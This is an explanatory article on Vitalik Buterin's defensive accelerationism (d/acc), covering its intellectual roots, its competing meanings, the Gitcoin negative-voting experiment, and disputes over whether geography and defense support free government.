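# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc): its origins, its claims and its disputes over AI

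## What is d/acc, and what prompted it?

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is an approach to technology that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin asks people to prioritize speeding up protective technologies, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, over those that make it easier to do harm, and to prefer forms of protection that do not concentrate power in a few hands. His major exception to acceleration is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, which he wants people to approach with unusual care.

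The "d" stands first for defense, and also for decentralization, democracy and "differential", which here means pushing some technologies harder than others. A little over a year later, Buterin (2025) summarized the program in *d/acc* as building things that shift the balance from attack toward defense without giving central authorities more power.

### The autumn of 2023

People in technology had been arguing all year about how fast AI should advance. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but the laboratories did not pause. Meanwhile, effective accelerationism (e/acc), a mostly online movement that wanted technological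 progress, including AI, to go as fast as possible, was gaining followers.

In October the second camp gained a well-known advocate in Marc Andreessen, who had co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so technology is the only source that can last. Technology and free markets together form what Andreessen, borrowing from the philosopher Nick Land, calls the "techno-capital machine", an upward spiral of falling prices, new wants and new inventions. He uses "accelerationism" to mean the deliberate effort to keep that spiral going, and he applies it to AI without reservation. He reasons that AI could prevent deaths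 from car crashes, pandemics and much else, so slowing it down would cause deaths, which he calls a form of murder.

Andreessen wrote that he and those who think like him are not utopians. Meyer (2023) rejected that claim in Fortune the next day, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. In his survey of responses to the manifesto, Buterin lists the economists Noah Smith, Robin Hanson and Joshua Gans as more favorable and the journalist Ezra Klein as more critical.

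Then, on November 17, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within days. The board gave little explanation, and much of the public argument was about whether OpenAI was moving too fast toward something dangerous. Buterin published his essay on November 27 and treated Altman's firing and return as a warning against leaving such decisions to a few people.

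Buterin created Ethereum at 19, and it became the second most valuable blockchain after Bitcoin. (A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain together, so that no single company controls it.) He had also been writing about technology and government for years. Only part of the new essay concerns cryptocurrency, and much of it deals with pandemics, war, surveillance and the future of the human species. In *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, published in Fortune, Roberts (2023) presented the 10,000-word piece as an answer to Andreessen. Roberts noted that Buterin accepts many of Andreessen's points, including his complaint that fear and heavy regulation have held back biotechnology, and praised Buterin for arguing without contempt for people who disagree.

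The range of people who commented on Buterin's essay before publication helps to explain its reach. Buterin thanks, among others, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm. Two days after the essay appeared, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen posted a long commentary, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023). He liked that Buterin did not reduce his position to a slogan such as "stop" or "go faster" and tried to combine aims that people usually set against each other, but he also disagreed with a fair amount of the essay.

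### Three views of the road ahead

Buterin includes three small captioned pictures of a path near the top of the essay. The first, which he labels the anti-technology view, is captioned "safety behind, dystopia ahead". Someone who holds this view has good reason to stop or turn back, because every step forward leads away from safety.

His second picture shows the accelerationists' view, in which the dangers are behind us and utopia lies ahead. On this view, standing still is the risky choice, and the main question left is how fast to move.

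The third picture is Buterin's own. In it, the dangers are behind, as the accelerationists believe, but the road ahead splits into good and bad branches. A traveler can go wrong by staying near the danger too long or by rushing into a bad branch. Choosing well takes time, so avoiding one mistake raises the risk of the other. Much of the later dispute over d/acc is about how much time the choice needs and who gets to make it.

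Buterin's drawing of a fork slightly oversimplifies technological change. Societies develop thousands of technologies at once, at different speeds, rather than choosing one branch and abandoning the rest. A dangerous technology may arrive before or after the one that guards against it. Buterin wants the protective technologies to arrive sooner, and this practical advice fits how technology develops better than his drawing does.

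### Why delay is costly

Buterin begins with the case for speed. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy since 1900 in Africa and in countries including Japan, India, Russia and Argentina. The two world wars appear as sharp dips, and the 1918 influenza pandemic and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward are visible on a closer look. After each, life expectancy recovers and keeps rising, ending far above where it started in rich and poor regions alike. Buterin concludes that even the century's worst calamities were small compared with the steady gains from food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure.

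If ten years of progress are worth that much, then ten years of delay do great harm, though the harm is hard to see. People who die before a drug arrives aren't identified as victims of the delay, because their disease had no treatment at the time. Buterin thinks regulators and medical ethicists weigh this badly. He caricatures them as treating twenty deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a late treatment as a statistic. He cites the slow approval of Covid tests and of Covid and malaria vaccines. He suspects that delay will matter even more in the future, because the gains could exceed almost anyone's expectations if biotechnology advances as far over the next 75 years as computers did over the last 75.

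Buterin also thinks fear of growth has done harm. He links the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, which held that rising population and industry would exhaust the Earth's resources, to China's one-child policy and to forced sterilizations in India. So when he does argue for caution, he does so "with a heavy heart". In the 2025 restatement, he again described the harm from any delay as hard to overstate.

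The life expectancy chart is strong evidence against slowing all technology, since a world that had frozen its technology in 1900 would have lost billions of years of human life. But the chart combines the effects of all technologies over a century, so it is weak evidence about what would follow from delaying any particular one. Nielsen, who shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology down, gives the examples of asbestos, the pesticide DDT, and the ozone-destroying chemicals known as CFCs, all of which people were right to restrict or give up. He adds that some of the largest improvements in human life, such as voting and civil rights, were new social arrangements rather than inventions. Nielsen doubts that Buterin would disagree, and the essay supports that reading, because Buterin next turns from "technology as a whole" to the question of which technologies are good.

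### Why direction matters

He answers that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that some can undo the damage others cause. Profit-seeking will not produce the right mix by itself, he argues, so people have to choose it. His evidence comes from the environment.

He starts with climate change, the big exception to a century of improvement. He does not expect it to end humanity, but he cites research suggesting that it could cause a hundred million excess deaths by 2100, and a Swiss Re Institute study in which the poorest countries lose as much as a quarter of their output in the worst case. He is hopeful because of the recent success of solar power and the way people handled earlier environmental problems.

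London's air, for example, is far cleaner than it was during the Great Smog of 1952 or in the late nineteenth century, when pollution was even heavier and Londoners lived with it. Buterin saw the last part of a similar change on his visits to China. Heavy smog was normal there in 2014, at levels that by one estimate shortened lives by more than five years, but by 2020 the air often seemed to him as clean as in many Western cities.

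The ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light, has been recovering for decades. Buterin credits international agreements such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. His third case is the fall in the price of solar panels. He argues that this happened because decades of public concern about the climate drew engineers to the problem and persuaded companies and governments to pay for research, and that it was not inevitable.

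Andreessen draws a different lesson from much the same history. In the manifesto, he argues that technologically advanced societies improve their environment while stagnant ones ruin it, citing the Soviet Union as proof of the latter. Buterin agrees that one generation of technology often repairs the damage of the last, but denies that this happens automatically. He argues that the air got cleaner and the ozone hole closed because people decided to fix these problems and public debate pushed governments and businesses to act, not because of what Andreessen calls the "techno-capital machine".

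The three cases are not equally strong evidence. Ozone is the clearest example of deliberate action, since a manufacturer had no obvious reason to drop a profitable chemical because of damage high in the atmosphere. But it involved restricting a technology, and Nielsen counts CFCs among the technologies that people gave up. Solar power looks much more like d/acc, because the effort went into speeding up the helpful technology until it could compete on price, though markets did much of that work once early funding was in place. Buterin mostly asserts that people made the air cleaner, and names no law or invention. The cases support his claim that intention matters, but they give less support to the idea that building good things is enough without also stopping some bad ones.

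Nielsen reads the same record as a feedback loop in which a growing threat provokes a growing response. He cites the ozone treaties, carbon taxes and the steady fall in the price of solar panels. He worries about threats that leave no time for this loop to work. Londoners had decades to change their minds about smog, but a technology that was easy to make and able to destroy a civilization would not allow that. He also asks Buterin how exactly the market should change if profit does not reward safety. He notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he finds no specific proposal in Buterin's essay.

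### Attack and defense

To say which direction is good, Buterin uses the offense-defense balance, an idea from the study of war that compares how easy it is to attack with how easy it is to defend, given the available technology. He uses "attack" broadly to mean anything people do against the interests of others that those others feel they have to react to.

Email, for example, favors the attacker, because sending a million junk messages costs almost nothing, while catching them takes elaborate filters and constant attention. Most users hardly notice the problem because they depend on a large company to filter their mail. But Buterin observes that the need to fend off spam has left email in the hands of a few big providers and made it very hard to start a new one or run a mail server at home.

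He expects the same thing to happen on a larger scale wherever attacking is easy. A world where defending is easier than attacking is better first because fewer people get hurt and less effort is wasted. It also allows more freedom. If software is hard to break into, governments have less excuse to invade everyone's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, they have less reason to go after people who spread a disease. Buterin concedes that this does not work everywhere, and he does not want to live in a world where everyone wears body armor.

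### The main texts

- November 27, 2023: Buterin introduces d/acc in *My techno-optimism*.
- January 5, 2025: Buterin restates the program in *d/acc: one year later* and takes up the question of what to do if superintelligence is only a few years away.
- July 10, 2025: Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, answers a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone, arguing that the humans in it would have powerful new technology to defend themselves with.
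- November 28, 2026: Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, disputes the writer Scott Alexander's case for letting safety-minded companies race ahead to build the most powerful AI first. The initials stand for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the course that Alexander opposes.

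## Where did its ideas come from?

In the 2023 essay, Buterin traced the core of d/acc to differential technology development, the idea of advancing protective technologies before or faster than the dangerous ones they guard against. A month later, he placed his work on Ethereum in the tradition of the cypherpunks, programmers who defended privacy with cryptography. He also drew on his experience with charitable funds and gatherings. Other writers had published parts of the same idea decades earlier, but he did not cite them in these essays, and any influence they had on him may have been indirect.

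### The cypherpunks

The cypherpunks began meeting in California in 1992 and kept in touch through an email list. They wanted people to protect their own privacy with encryption software instead of waiting for laws. Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, read a one-page statement at the founding meeting. He had written it in 1988 and handed it out at conferences of cryptographers and hackers.

In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May (1992) predicted that people would soon trade and sign contracts over computer networks without learning each other's legal names, and that governments would then lose much of their power to tax and regulate. The tools he listed for this included zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Decades later, these proofs are among the main technologies that Buterin recommends.

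May openly predicted that people would sell state secrets and stolen goods anonymously, and that there would even be markets for assassination, but he thought none of this would stop the technology from spreading. In a 1993 email, he wrote that some in his circle expected strong cryptography to weaken the state and perhaps bring it down quite suddenly.

Eric Hughes, another early member, wrote the milder *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), in which he defined privacy as the power to choose what to reveal about oneself. Someone who buys a magazine with cash does not have to tell the clerk who they are, and Hughes wanted electronic payments to work the same way. He did not expect governments or companies to grant privacy out of kindness, so he thought cypherpunks had to write the software themselves and give it away. Nobody can shut down a program that runs on enough computers. But he added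 that privacy would spread only if people adopted the tools together, for the common good.

Buterin is closer to Hughes than to May. He kept the method of publishing free software that protects people without a central guardian, and the aim of letting people prove only what they need to. He dropped May's tolerance for the damage, because d/acc is meant to make attacking harder and an anonymous market for assassinations makes it easier. In his December 28, 2023 essay *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again*, Buterin (2023) hopes for payment systems that keep honest users' transactions private while preventing known criminals from hiding among them.

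Buterin also dropped the cypherpunks' hostility to government. In *My techno-optimism*, he tells libertarians that d/acc allows some government intervention now, at least where cultural pressure fails, to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later. Others in the Ethereum world still hold the older view. In *The History and Philosophy of Cypherpunk*, a talk at an Ethereum developers' conference, Hampshire, Halpin and Ben Guirat (2024) described the movement's goal as abolishing the state.

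Buterin's two 2023 essays mention the economist David Friedman, but not May or Hughes. By Buterin's account, Friedman's book *Future Imperfect* (2008) forecasts a compromise in which surveillance of the physical world keeps increasing while cryptography keeps life online private, perhaps more private than before. Buterin writes that this was long one of his big hopes for freedom, but by 2023 he thought it was far from guaranteed. Many online services, including Twitter, required people to log in to read anything and blocked VPNs, which hide a user's location.

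The early manifestos differ most from d/acc in expecting the technology to spread on its own. May called it "essentially unstoppable", and Hughes expected cryptography to spread over the whole globe whatever the law said. They were partly right, since the United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed because code crosses borders so easily. But making encryption available did not get most people to use it. Buterin points out that PGP, a program for encrypting and signing email, largely failed for decades to put cryptographic keys in everyone's hands. Cryptocurrency eventually gave millions of people such keys because they needed them to hold money. He concludes that good tools also need incentives and a community that insists on using them well.

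The December essay also includes cryptocurrency in the wider program. Buterin admits that the field had drifted from its ideals since about 2017. When a transaction cost over $100 at the market's peaks, only gamblers would still pay. But he thinks the field's dangers make it a good place to test defenses. Thieves constantly attack users, whose principles keep them from relying on one company or government for security, so they have to find open ways to protect themselves. He expects people elsewhere to borrow the methods that work. That is a reasonable hope, although some of the attacks happen only because cryptocurrency is so easy to steal and so hard to recover.

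### Differential technology development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development". In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) discussed dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Nielsen (2024) credits him with the term but notes that the concept is older.

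The proposal makes most sense to someone who doubts that bans can last. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg starts from Bostrom's conjecture that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide. If that is true, a ban can only delay a technology, but people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long ocean voyages. If they had come first, he argues, the Americas could have escaped the huge epidemics that followed contact with Europeans.

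Buterin refers his readers to a 2022 paper from Oxford and reproduces a diagram from it. In that paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, ask governments, charities and companies to consider technologies together, because one can reduce the risk from another. Anders Sandberg is one of the authors. They describe four ways to reduce harm:

- Delay the dangerous technology. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle.
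- Develop safety technologies, which modify the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s, the United States fitted nuclear weapons with locks that only a code could open.
- Develop defensive technologies, which protect people without changing the source of danger. A vaccine leaves a virus as it was but makes people less vulnerable to it.
- Develop substitutes, which provide a similar benefit with less risk. Solar panels produce electricity without the emissions of a coal plant.

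The categories are not always distinct. Sandberg counts seat belts and crumple zones as defensive because they leave the car's basic technology alone, but one could just as easily say that they modify the car. A technology that seems promising may also do little in practice. For example, military officers resented the locks on nuclear weapons, and Sandberg reports that someone may have deliberately set the codes to a string of zeros.

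This works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg gives an example of failed foresight. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to shape surfaces so that they would not reflect radar. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. Foresight is easier in other cases. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than chemical explosives because they knew how much more energy nuclear reactions release.

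Sandberg also explains why speeding up protective technologies may work better than banning dangerous ones. After reviewing many attempts to control technology, he finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, as with human reproductive cloning, or when a single body can decide on a ban and enforce it. File sharing met none of these conditions and survived years of prosecution. A deadly technology that someone could make cheaply in a small laboratory would be very hard to ban.

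He also argues that if many groups can each release something harmful, one group's misjudgment is enough to cause a disaster, so the danger grows with the number of groups. The same logic is reassuring for protective technology, because a project will still go ahead if one funder says yes, even if most wrongly turn it down.

### Is d/acc a re-branding?

Much of the writing on differential technology development comes from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Buterin tells them that d/acc is a "re-branding" of their idea with a greater emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He says this in a list addressed to eight audiences, where he also calls d/acc a subspecies of e/acc, of techno-libertarianism and of solarpunk, a movement that imagines a green, high-tech future. The remark is therefore partly an invitation to effective altruists,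 and its accuracy needs checking against the older texts.

The "defense" in d/acc gives the same central advice as the older idea of differential technology development. Sandberg also shares d/acc's preference for building over banning. Liberal values were part of the older idea too. Sandberg lists freedom to innovate among its advantages and calls that freedom very important to an open society. Nielsen, writing shortly after Buterin, describes the task as aligning the values and institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential technology development.

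The commitment to decentralization is a bigger change. *Technological Metamodernism*, a book in dialogue form that its author is publishing online, points out that a world government with perfect surveillance could practice differential technology development very thoroughly, by finding and stopping anyone working on something dangerous and spending heavily on defenses. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that if a technology ever let small groups devastate civilization, preventing this might require extremely effective policing and global governance. Buterin wants to avoid that kind of control almost as much as the disaster it is meant to prevent. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said his essay was received warmly partly because he took seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that it will create a totalitarian world government.

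Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Someone who cared only about reducing the risk might want one world office to check every order. A supporter of d/acc would see that concentration of power as a serious drawback and look for a way to screen orders without it. A technology that reduces risk can therefore still fail d/acc's second test, which is decentralization.

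Buterin also includes tools that have little to do with defense. He admits that critics could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" when he applies the word to software that helps people find points of agreement, and suggests "democracy acceleration" as a better name. The Oxford group had considered a similar extension. In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods and the design of institutions. They chose the narrower term because they wanted to reach researchers who study responsible innovation, and it best fit that literature.

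Buterin took an existing method for reducing risk and added a political condition that its inventors had left open, so "re-branding" understates what he did.

### Earlier ideas about defense

People have tried to prevent aggression by improving defenses for well over two thousand years. Sandberg's oldest example is the school of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. The Mohists tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make conquest impractical. They wanted a peaceful but authoritarian social order, so a commitment to defense does not by itself lead to the open society Buterin has in mind.

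In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler applied similar thinking to machines that did not yet exist. They would be the size of molecules and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If someone released a dangerous kind, it could multiply and spread. Drexler proposed an "active shield" of tiny machines that would hunt down the dangerous ones, much as white blood cells attack bacteria. He called it active to distinguish it from a fixed wall. Its designers would have to prepare for threats invented by intelligent opponents, which is harder than preparing for accidents, and they would have to finish before the dangerous machines became common.

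Drexler's shield is a clear early example of putting protective technology first, but it fits poorly with the rest of d/acc. Whoever designs a defense that patrols the whole planet and decides what counts as a threat holds great power. Drexler wanted democracies to keep the lead in the new technology, while Buterin distrusts plans that depend on a leading power staying good.

Buterin does not mention Drexler, but Drexler's ideas could plausibly have reached him through Bostrom. In 2001, Drexler was chairman of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. In a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom described his paper on existential risks as an expanded version of a talk at a Foresight gathering. The published paper discusses active shields by name. Bostrom's term "existential risk" then passed into the effective altruist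 writing that Buterin credits. Foresight took up d/acc after 2023.

The vocabulary of attack and defense has a different history. In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why countries that want only to be safe still end up in arms races and wars. When one country arms itself for protection, its neighbors may feel threatened and arm too, which leaves everyone less safe. Jervis called this the security dilemma and argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

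Even peaceful countries have reason to strike first when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. If defense has the advantage and countries can arm in ways that plainly threaten nobody, they can all be safe at once. Technology and geography both affect the balance. Mountains, rivers and seas slow invaders, and Buterin later used this point to explain why some societies stay free. Jervis also stressed that mistaken beliefs about the balance can be as dangerous as real weakness. In 1914 Europe's leaders expected quick victories for whoever attacked first, but their armies spent years in trenches.

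Jervis's ideas strongly resemble d/acc, but Buterin does not cite him, and offense-defense language was common enough by 2023 that Buterin could have picked it up elsewhere. Jervis wrote about states and their armies, while Buterin applies the idea to viruses, hackers, spammers and liars. Some of Jervis's reasoning doesn't carry over, because a virus can't feel threatened by better vaccines and start an arms race in response. But governments can still fear one another's research. Jervis's point about telling defense from offense matters a great deal there, because a laboratory that studies deadly viruses to design vaccines may look from outside like one that is making weapons.

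### Buterin's own projects

Some of d/acc comes from things Buterin had tried himself. In 2020 he was advising Gitcoin, which funds public goods in the Ethereum community by matching small donations, using a formula that favors projects with many donors. After one funding round, people complained that Twitter influencers, whose contributions some users considered harmful, were among the biggest winners. Buterin proposed letting donors also pay to reduce a project's funding in the next round, but he reports that lots of people hated it.

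Buterin concluded from this that groups find it much harder to respond well to bad things than to good ones, which is why even quite democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. Protective tools, such as an easy way to block an unpleasant account, spare a community some of those decisions. This conclusion helps explain why he links defense so closely to democracy, though one unpopular experiment is weak evidence for a claim about human psychology.

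Buterin's interest in pandemics began in 2021, when the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a huge number of their coins unasked. The coins turned out to be worth a fortune, and the money paid for two organizations. CryptoRelief first responded to the Covid emergency in India and later worked on building up medical research there. Balvi funds ambitious projects against Covid and other airborne diseases, from air filtering to vaccines, and requires the results to be open source. Volunteers from Balvi commented on the 2023 essay before Buterin published it.

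Balvi took its inspiration from the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning the water supply. Their work protected everyone who drank the water, whether or not they took precautions. Buterin hopes that clean indoor air could do the same for airborne disease, so governments would not need mandates. The funds also illustrate Sandberg's point that protective work needs only one willing backer. They fit less well with the democratic side of d/acc, because one person's windfall paid for them and the public did not vote on how to spend it. The open-source rule partly makes up for this by letting anyone use and check the results.

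Zuzalu gave Buterin a chance to try out cypherpunk ideas in daily life. He started it as a two-month gathering in Montenegro in the spring of 2023, where about 200 people lived together and discussed subjects such as cryptography, longevity and new forms of government. Developers there built Zupass, an app that used zero-knowledge proofs to let residents show that they belonged to Zuzalu without revealing who they were. Residents used Zupass for anonymous polls on politically controversial and very personal questions. The app allowed each resident only one randomly generated identity per poll, so nobody could vote twice or see how anyone else had voted.

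Later that year, thousands of people used Zupass for tickets to Devconnect, an Ethereum conference. Buterin considered it an excellent example of d/acc because it blocked outsiders and duplicate voters without a central company that knew everyone's identity. However, it worked among people who were mostly friendly and comfortable with new software, and a national election would attract far more determined attackers.

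## What does the "d" stand for, and do its meanings fit together?

Buterin does not define the four words behind the "d" one by one, but he uses each to ask something different about a technology:

- Defensive: does it help people protect themselves more than it helps anyone harm them? The harm may come from an attacker or from nature.
- Decentralized: can people use it without depending on one company, government or expert body that could switch it off or turn it against them?
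- Democratic: does it leave decisions with the people they affect, or help those people decide together?
- Differential: should people speed it up ahead of other technologies, because of what it guards against?

Buterin usually pairs "decentralized" with "democratic", but the two can conflict. In 2016, when Ethereum's users had to decide whether to undo a large theft, some voted with a tool that weighted votes by holdings of ether, Ethereum's currency. In his *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, Buterin recalls that one supporter outvoted all the opponents combined. No central office controlled that vote, but it was hardly democratic. A democratic decision can also centralize power, as when an elected parliament gives sweeping powers to a single ministry.

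### From "or" to "and"

Buterin titled the relevant section of his 2023 essay "Defensive (or decentralization, or differential) acceleration" and added democracy to the list a few paragraphs later. The cryptocurrency outlet Unchained quoted only the three terms in the title and suggested that "democratic" would fit just as well, although Buterin had already included democracy. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), a ten-minute talk at an Ethereum conference, introduced a day of sessions on decentralization, democracy, "differential accelerated progress" and defensive technology.

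Buterin first offered the meanings of the "d" as alternatives, but by January 2025 he had combined them into "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Taken literally, this is much more demanding, because a project has to satisfy all of them.

Buterin defends the combination by describing the risks of dropping part of it. Some people want decentralized technology but do not care whether it favors defense. He argues that they may prevent one group from ruling the world, but as long as attacking is easy, they face either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. He has noticed that some people call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE".

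Others want defense and accept central control to get it. Buterin's extreme example is Bostrom's imagined world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads sound and video for machines to interpret. His mild example is a vaccine or food company that keeps its methods closed to public scrutiny. He objects that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. Governments funded risky virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. The WHO example is stronger, because the origin of the virus is still disputed.

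A third group wants decentralized defense without acceleration. Buterin objects that delay is harmful. He also argues that restraint is unstable, because whoever finds a deniable way to cheat will get ahead. He concedes that restraint can work for a while, and gives the limited spread of nuclear weapons as an example.

### From easier defense to freer government

Buterin thinks defense and freedom belong together for a reason, which he develops across both essays:

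1. People sometimes do things that others cannot simply put up with, such as spreading a deadly disease, breaking into computers or invading a country.
2. If potential victims cannot block the harm, they have to go after whoever causes it. That takes surveillance, an agreed definition of an offender and someone with the power to punish.
3. Groups make such decisions badly, and open participation can turn into mob justice, so a few people often end up with the power to punish.
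4. People can abuse that power, and a frightened public may accept a strong ruler in exchange for safety.
5. Better protection removes much of the need for such power, so a freer form of government has a better chance of surviving.

Buterin recommends tolerance, rather than a technical defense, for some of the things people dislike. An insult or a neighbor's way of life may hurt someone more than a punch, but Buterin thinks that trying to agree on which offenses to punish can be worse than putting up with some "weirdos and jerks". He turns to defensive technology where tolerance is unrealistic. Good tools for detecting scams and misinformation, for example, would give people less reason to fight over censorship.

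The argument covers both foreign invasion and policing at home, which need different evidence. A mountain range may keep out an army, but it doesn't stop hackers or superspreaders. Buterin supports the part about invasion with history and geography, and the part about punishment mainly with his experience at Gitcoin.

### What happened at Gitcoin

Gitcoin's matching formula is called quadratic funding. In the simplest version, the organizers take the square root of each donation, add up the roots and square the result to get the project's total funding. A hundred people who give $1 each produce a total of $10,000, while one person who gives $100 produces only $100. Sponsors pay the difference between a project's total and its donations, or as much of it as they can afford.

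In early 2020, sponsors provided $75,000 to match donations to media projects. For the first few days, @antiprosynth, a Twitter account that promoted Ethereum and argued with Bitcoin enthusiasts, led the round. At one point it stood to receive more than $20,000 in matching money, though this later fell to $11,316. Buterin discussed two complaints in a review that the technology site HackerNoon republished. Some people thought tweeting was too easy to deserve that much. Others doubted that it was a public good, since marketing can help one community at another's expense.

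Buterin compared the problem to a stock market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced share, so the price reflects the hopes of its most enthusiastic supporters. *Negative votes in quadratic funding* describes his remedy, letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, as a natural extension of quadratic voting, in which someone can cast n votes for or against a candidate at a cost of n². In the simple funding formula, a donation against a project subtracts its square root. If ten people give $1 each and two people pay $1 each to oppose the project, the sum of the square roots falls from 10 to 8, and the total funding, which is the square of that sum, falls from $100 to $64.

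He warned beforehand that this might go badly, because mobs are at their worst when they are against something. As an alternative, he suggested that an appointed board could screen out bad projects before donors chose among the rest.

Gitcoin tried negative votes that spring. Buterin reported in his next review, also on HackerNoon (2020), that very few people used them and that they made almost no difference to the results. But some people actively opposed the feature, and some donors deliberately gave money to everyone who had received a negative vote. Gitcoin later wrote that the experiment "didn't fare well".

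In the 2023 essay, Buterin presents this as a small example of a general human weakness. The reviews he wrote at the time suggest that people dislike punishing one another in public, but they don't show that groups punish badly. There were so few negative votes that nobody could learn whether the community would have judged bad projects fairly. Many opponents also told him that they would mind less if Gitcoin hid the negative votes, so they may have objected to public shaming more than to the penalty itself.

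In 2020 Buterin also concluded that some way of filtering out bad projects would eventually be needed, and that any version would raise the same social problems. Defensive technology does not help much with this, because a donor who thinks a project is harmful cannot stop shared money from going to it in the way a Twitter user can block an account. After the following round, Buterin reported less quarreling, but he was still watching for a case where part of the community wanted to fund something another part considered very harmful.

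### Mountains, castles and harbors

Switzerland is Buterin's favorite historical example. Its provinces, the cantons, hold a great deal of power, its citizens settle major questions by referendum, and many of them do not know who the president is. He credits some of this to skillful politics and much of the rest to the mountains, which he said in the 80,000 Hours interview protected the country while Nazi-held territory surrounded it for about four years.

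He also cites Zomia, the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia and southern China, where people stayed out of reach of lowland states for centuries. The example comes from *The Art of Not Being Governed* by the political scientist James C. Scott. Buterin's opposite case is the Eurasian steppe, open grassland with nothing to stop an army on horseback. People there had to conquer or be conquered, and he thinks this bred despotism. The historian Sarah Paine similarly contrasts continental powers with maritime ones, which the sea protects and which live by trade. Buterin concludes that people do best where trade is easy and invasion is hard.

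Albania, North Korea and Denmark are counterexamples. Albania is mountainous too, and its communist ruler Enver Hoxha filled it with well over a hundred thousand concrete bunkers to resist invasion, but it was one of the most repressive states in Europe. North Korea's mountains, huge army and nuclear weapons make it extremely difficult to invade, which mainly benefits its rulers. Denmark is flat and surrendered to Germany within hours in 1940, yet it is among the freest countries in the world.

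The medieval castle is a harder case for Buterin because it offered strong and, in one sense, decentralized defense. Europe had thousands of castles, and no single ruler controlled them all. But each castle protected a lord, and the peasants who sheltered there in wartime had to obey him the rest of the time.

The end of the castle fits Buterin's argument better. Once cannons could break down the walls, kings who could afford artillery gained power over the lords, much as he would expect when attacking becomes easier. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he agreed with the host, Rob Wiblin, that people underrate how often changes in weapons and fortifications have reshaped states.

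In the 2025 essay, Buterin says he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". He doesn't explain the difference, but it is presumably about whom the defense protects. Mountains shield everyone in the valley behind them, while a castle shields its owner, even from his own subjects. In this sense, a cheap air filter that any household can run is like the mountains, and a private bunker is like the castle.

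The contrast shows why Buterin needs decentralization as a separate condition. In the same essay, he describes an "inherent tie" between defense and free government, but it holds in only one direction, because easy defense helps tyrannies survive as well as free societies.

Research on geography gives little support to the claim about mountains. Jimenez Ayora and Ulubasoglu (2015) compared 187 countries and concluded that rugged terrain is an underlying cause of weak states, because it makes it harder for groups within a country to cooperate. They link such terrain to poor rule of law, low tax revenue and civil violence. A weak state may have suited the people of Zomia, who were avoiding states, but Buterin also wants healthy, open government, which is difficult to maintain without reliable courts.

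The evidence about the sea is more favorable. In *Harbors and Democracy*, Gerring, Wig and colleagues (2018) found that places around the world tended to be less democratic the farther they were from natural harbors, whether they compared whole countries or small squares on a map. They suggest that harbors help democracy through economic development, the movement of people, the spread of ideas and a reliance on navies for defense.

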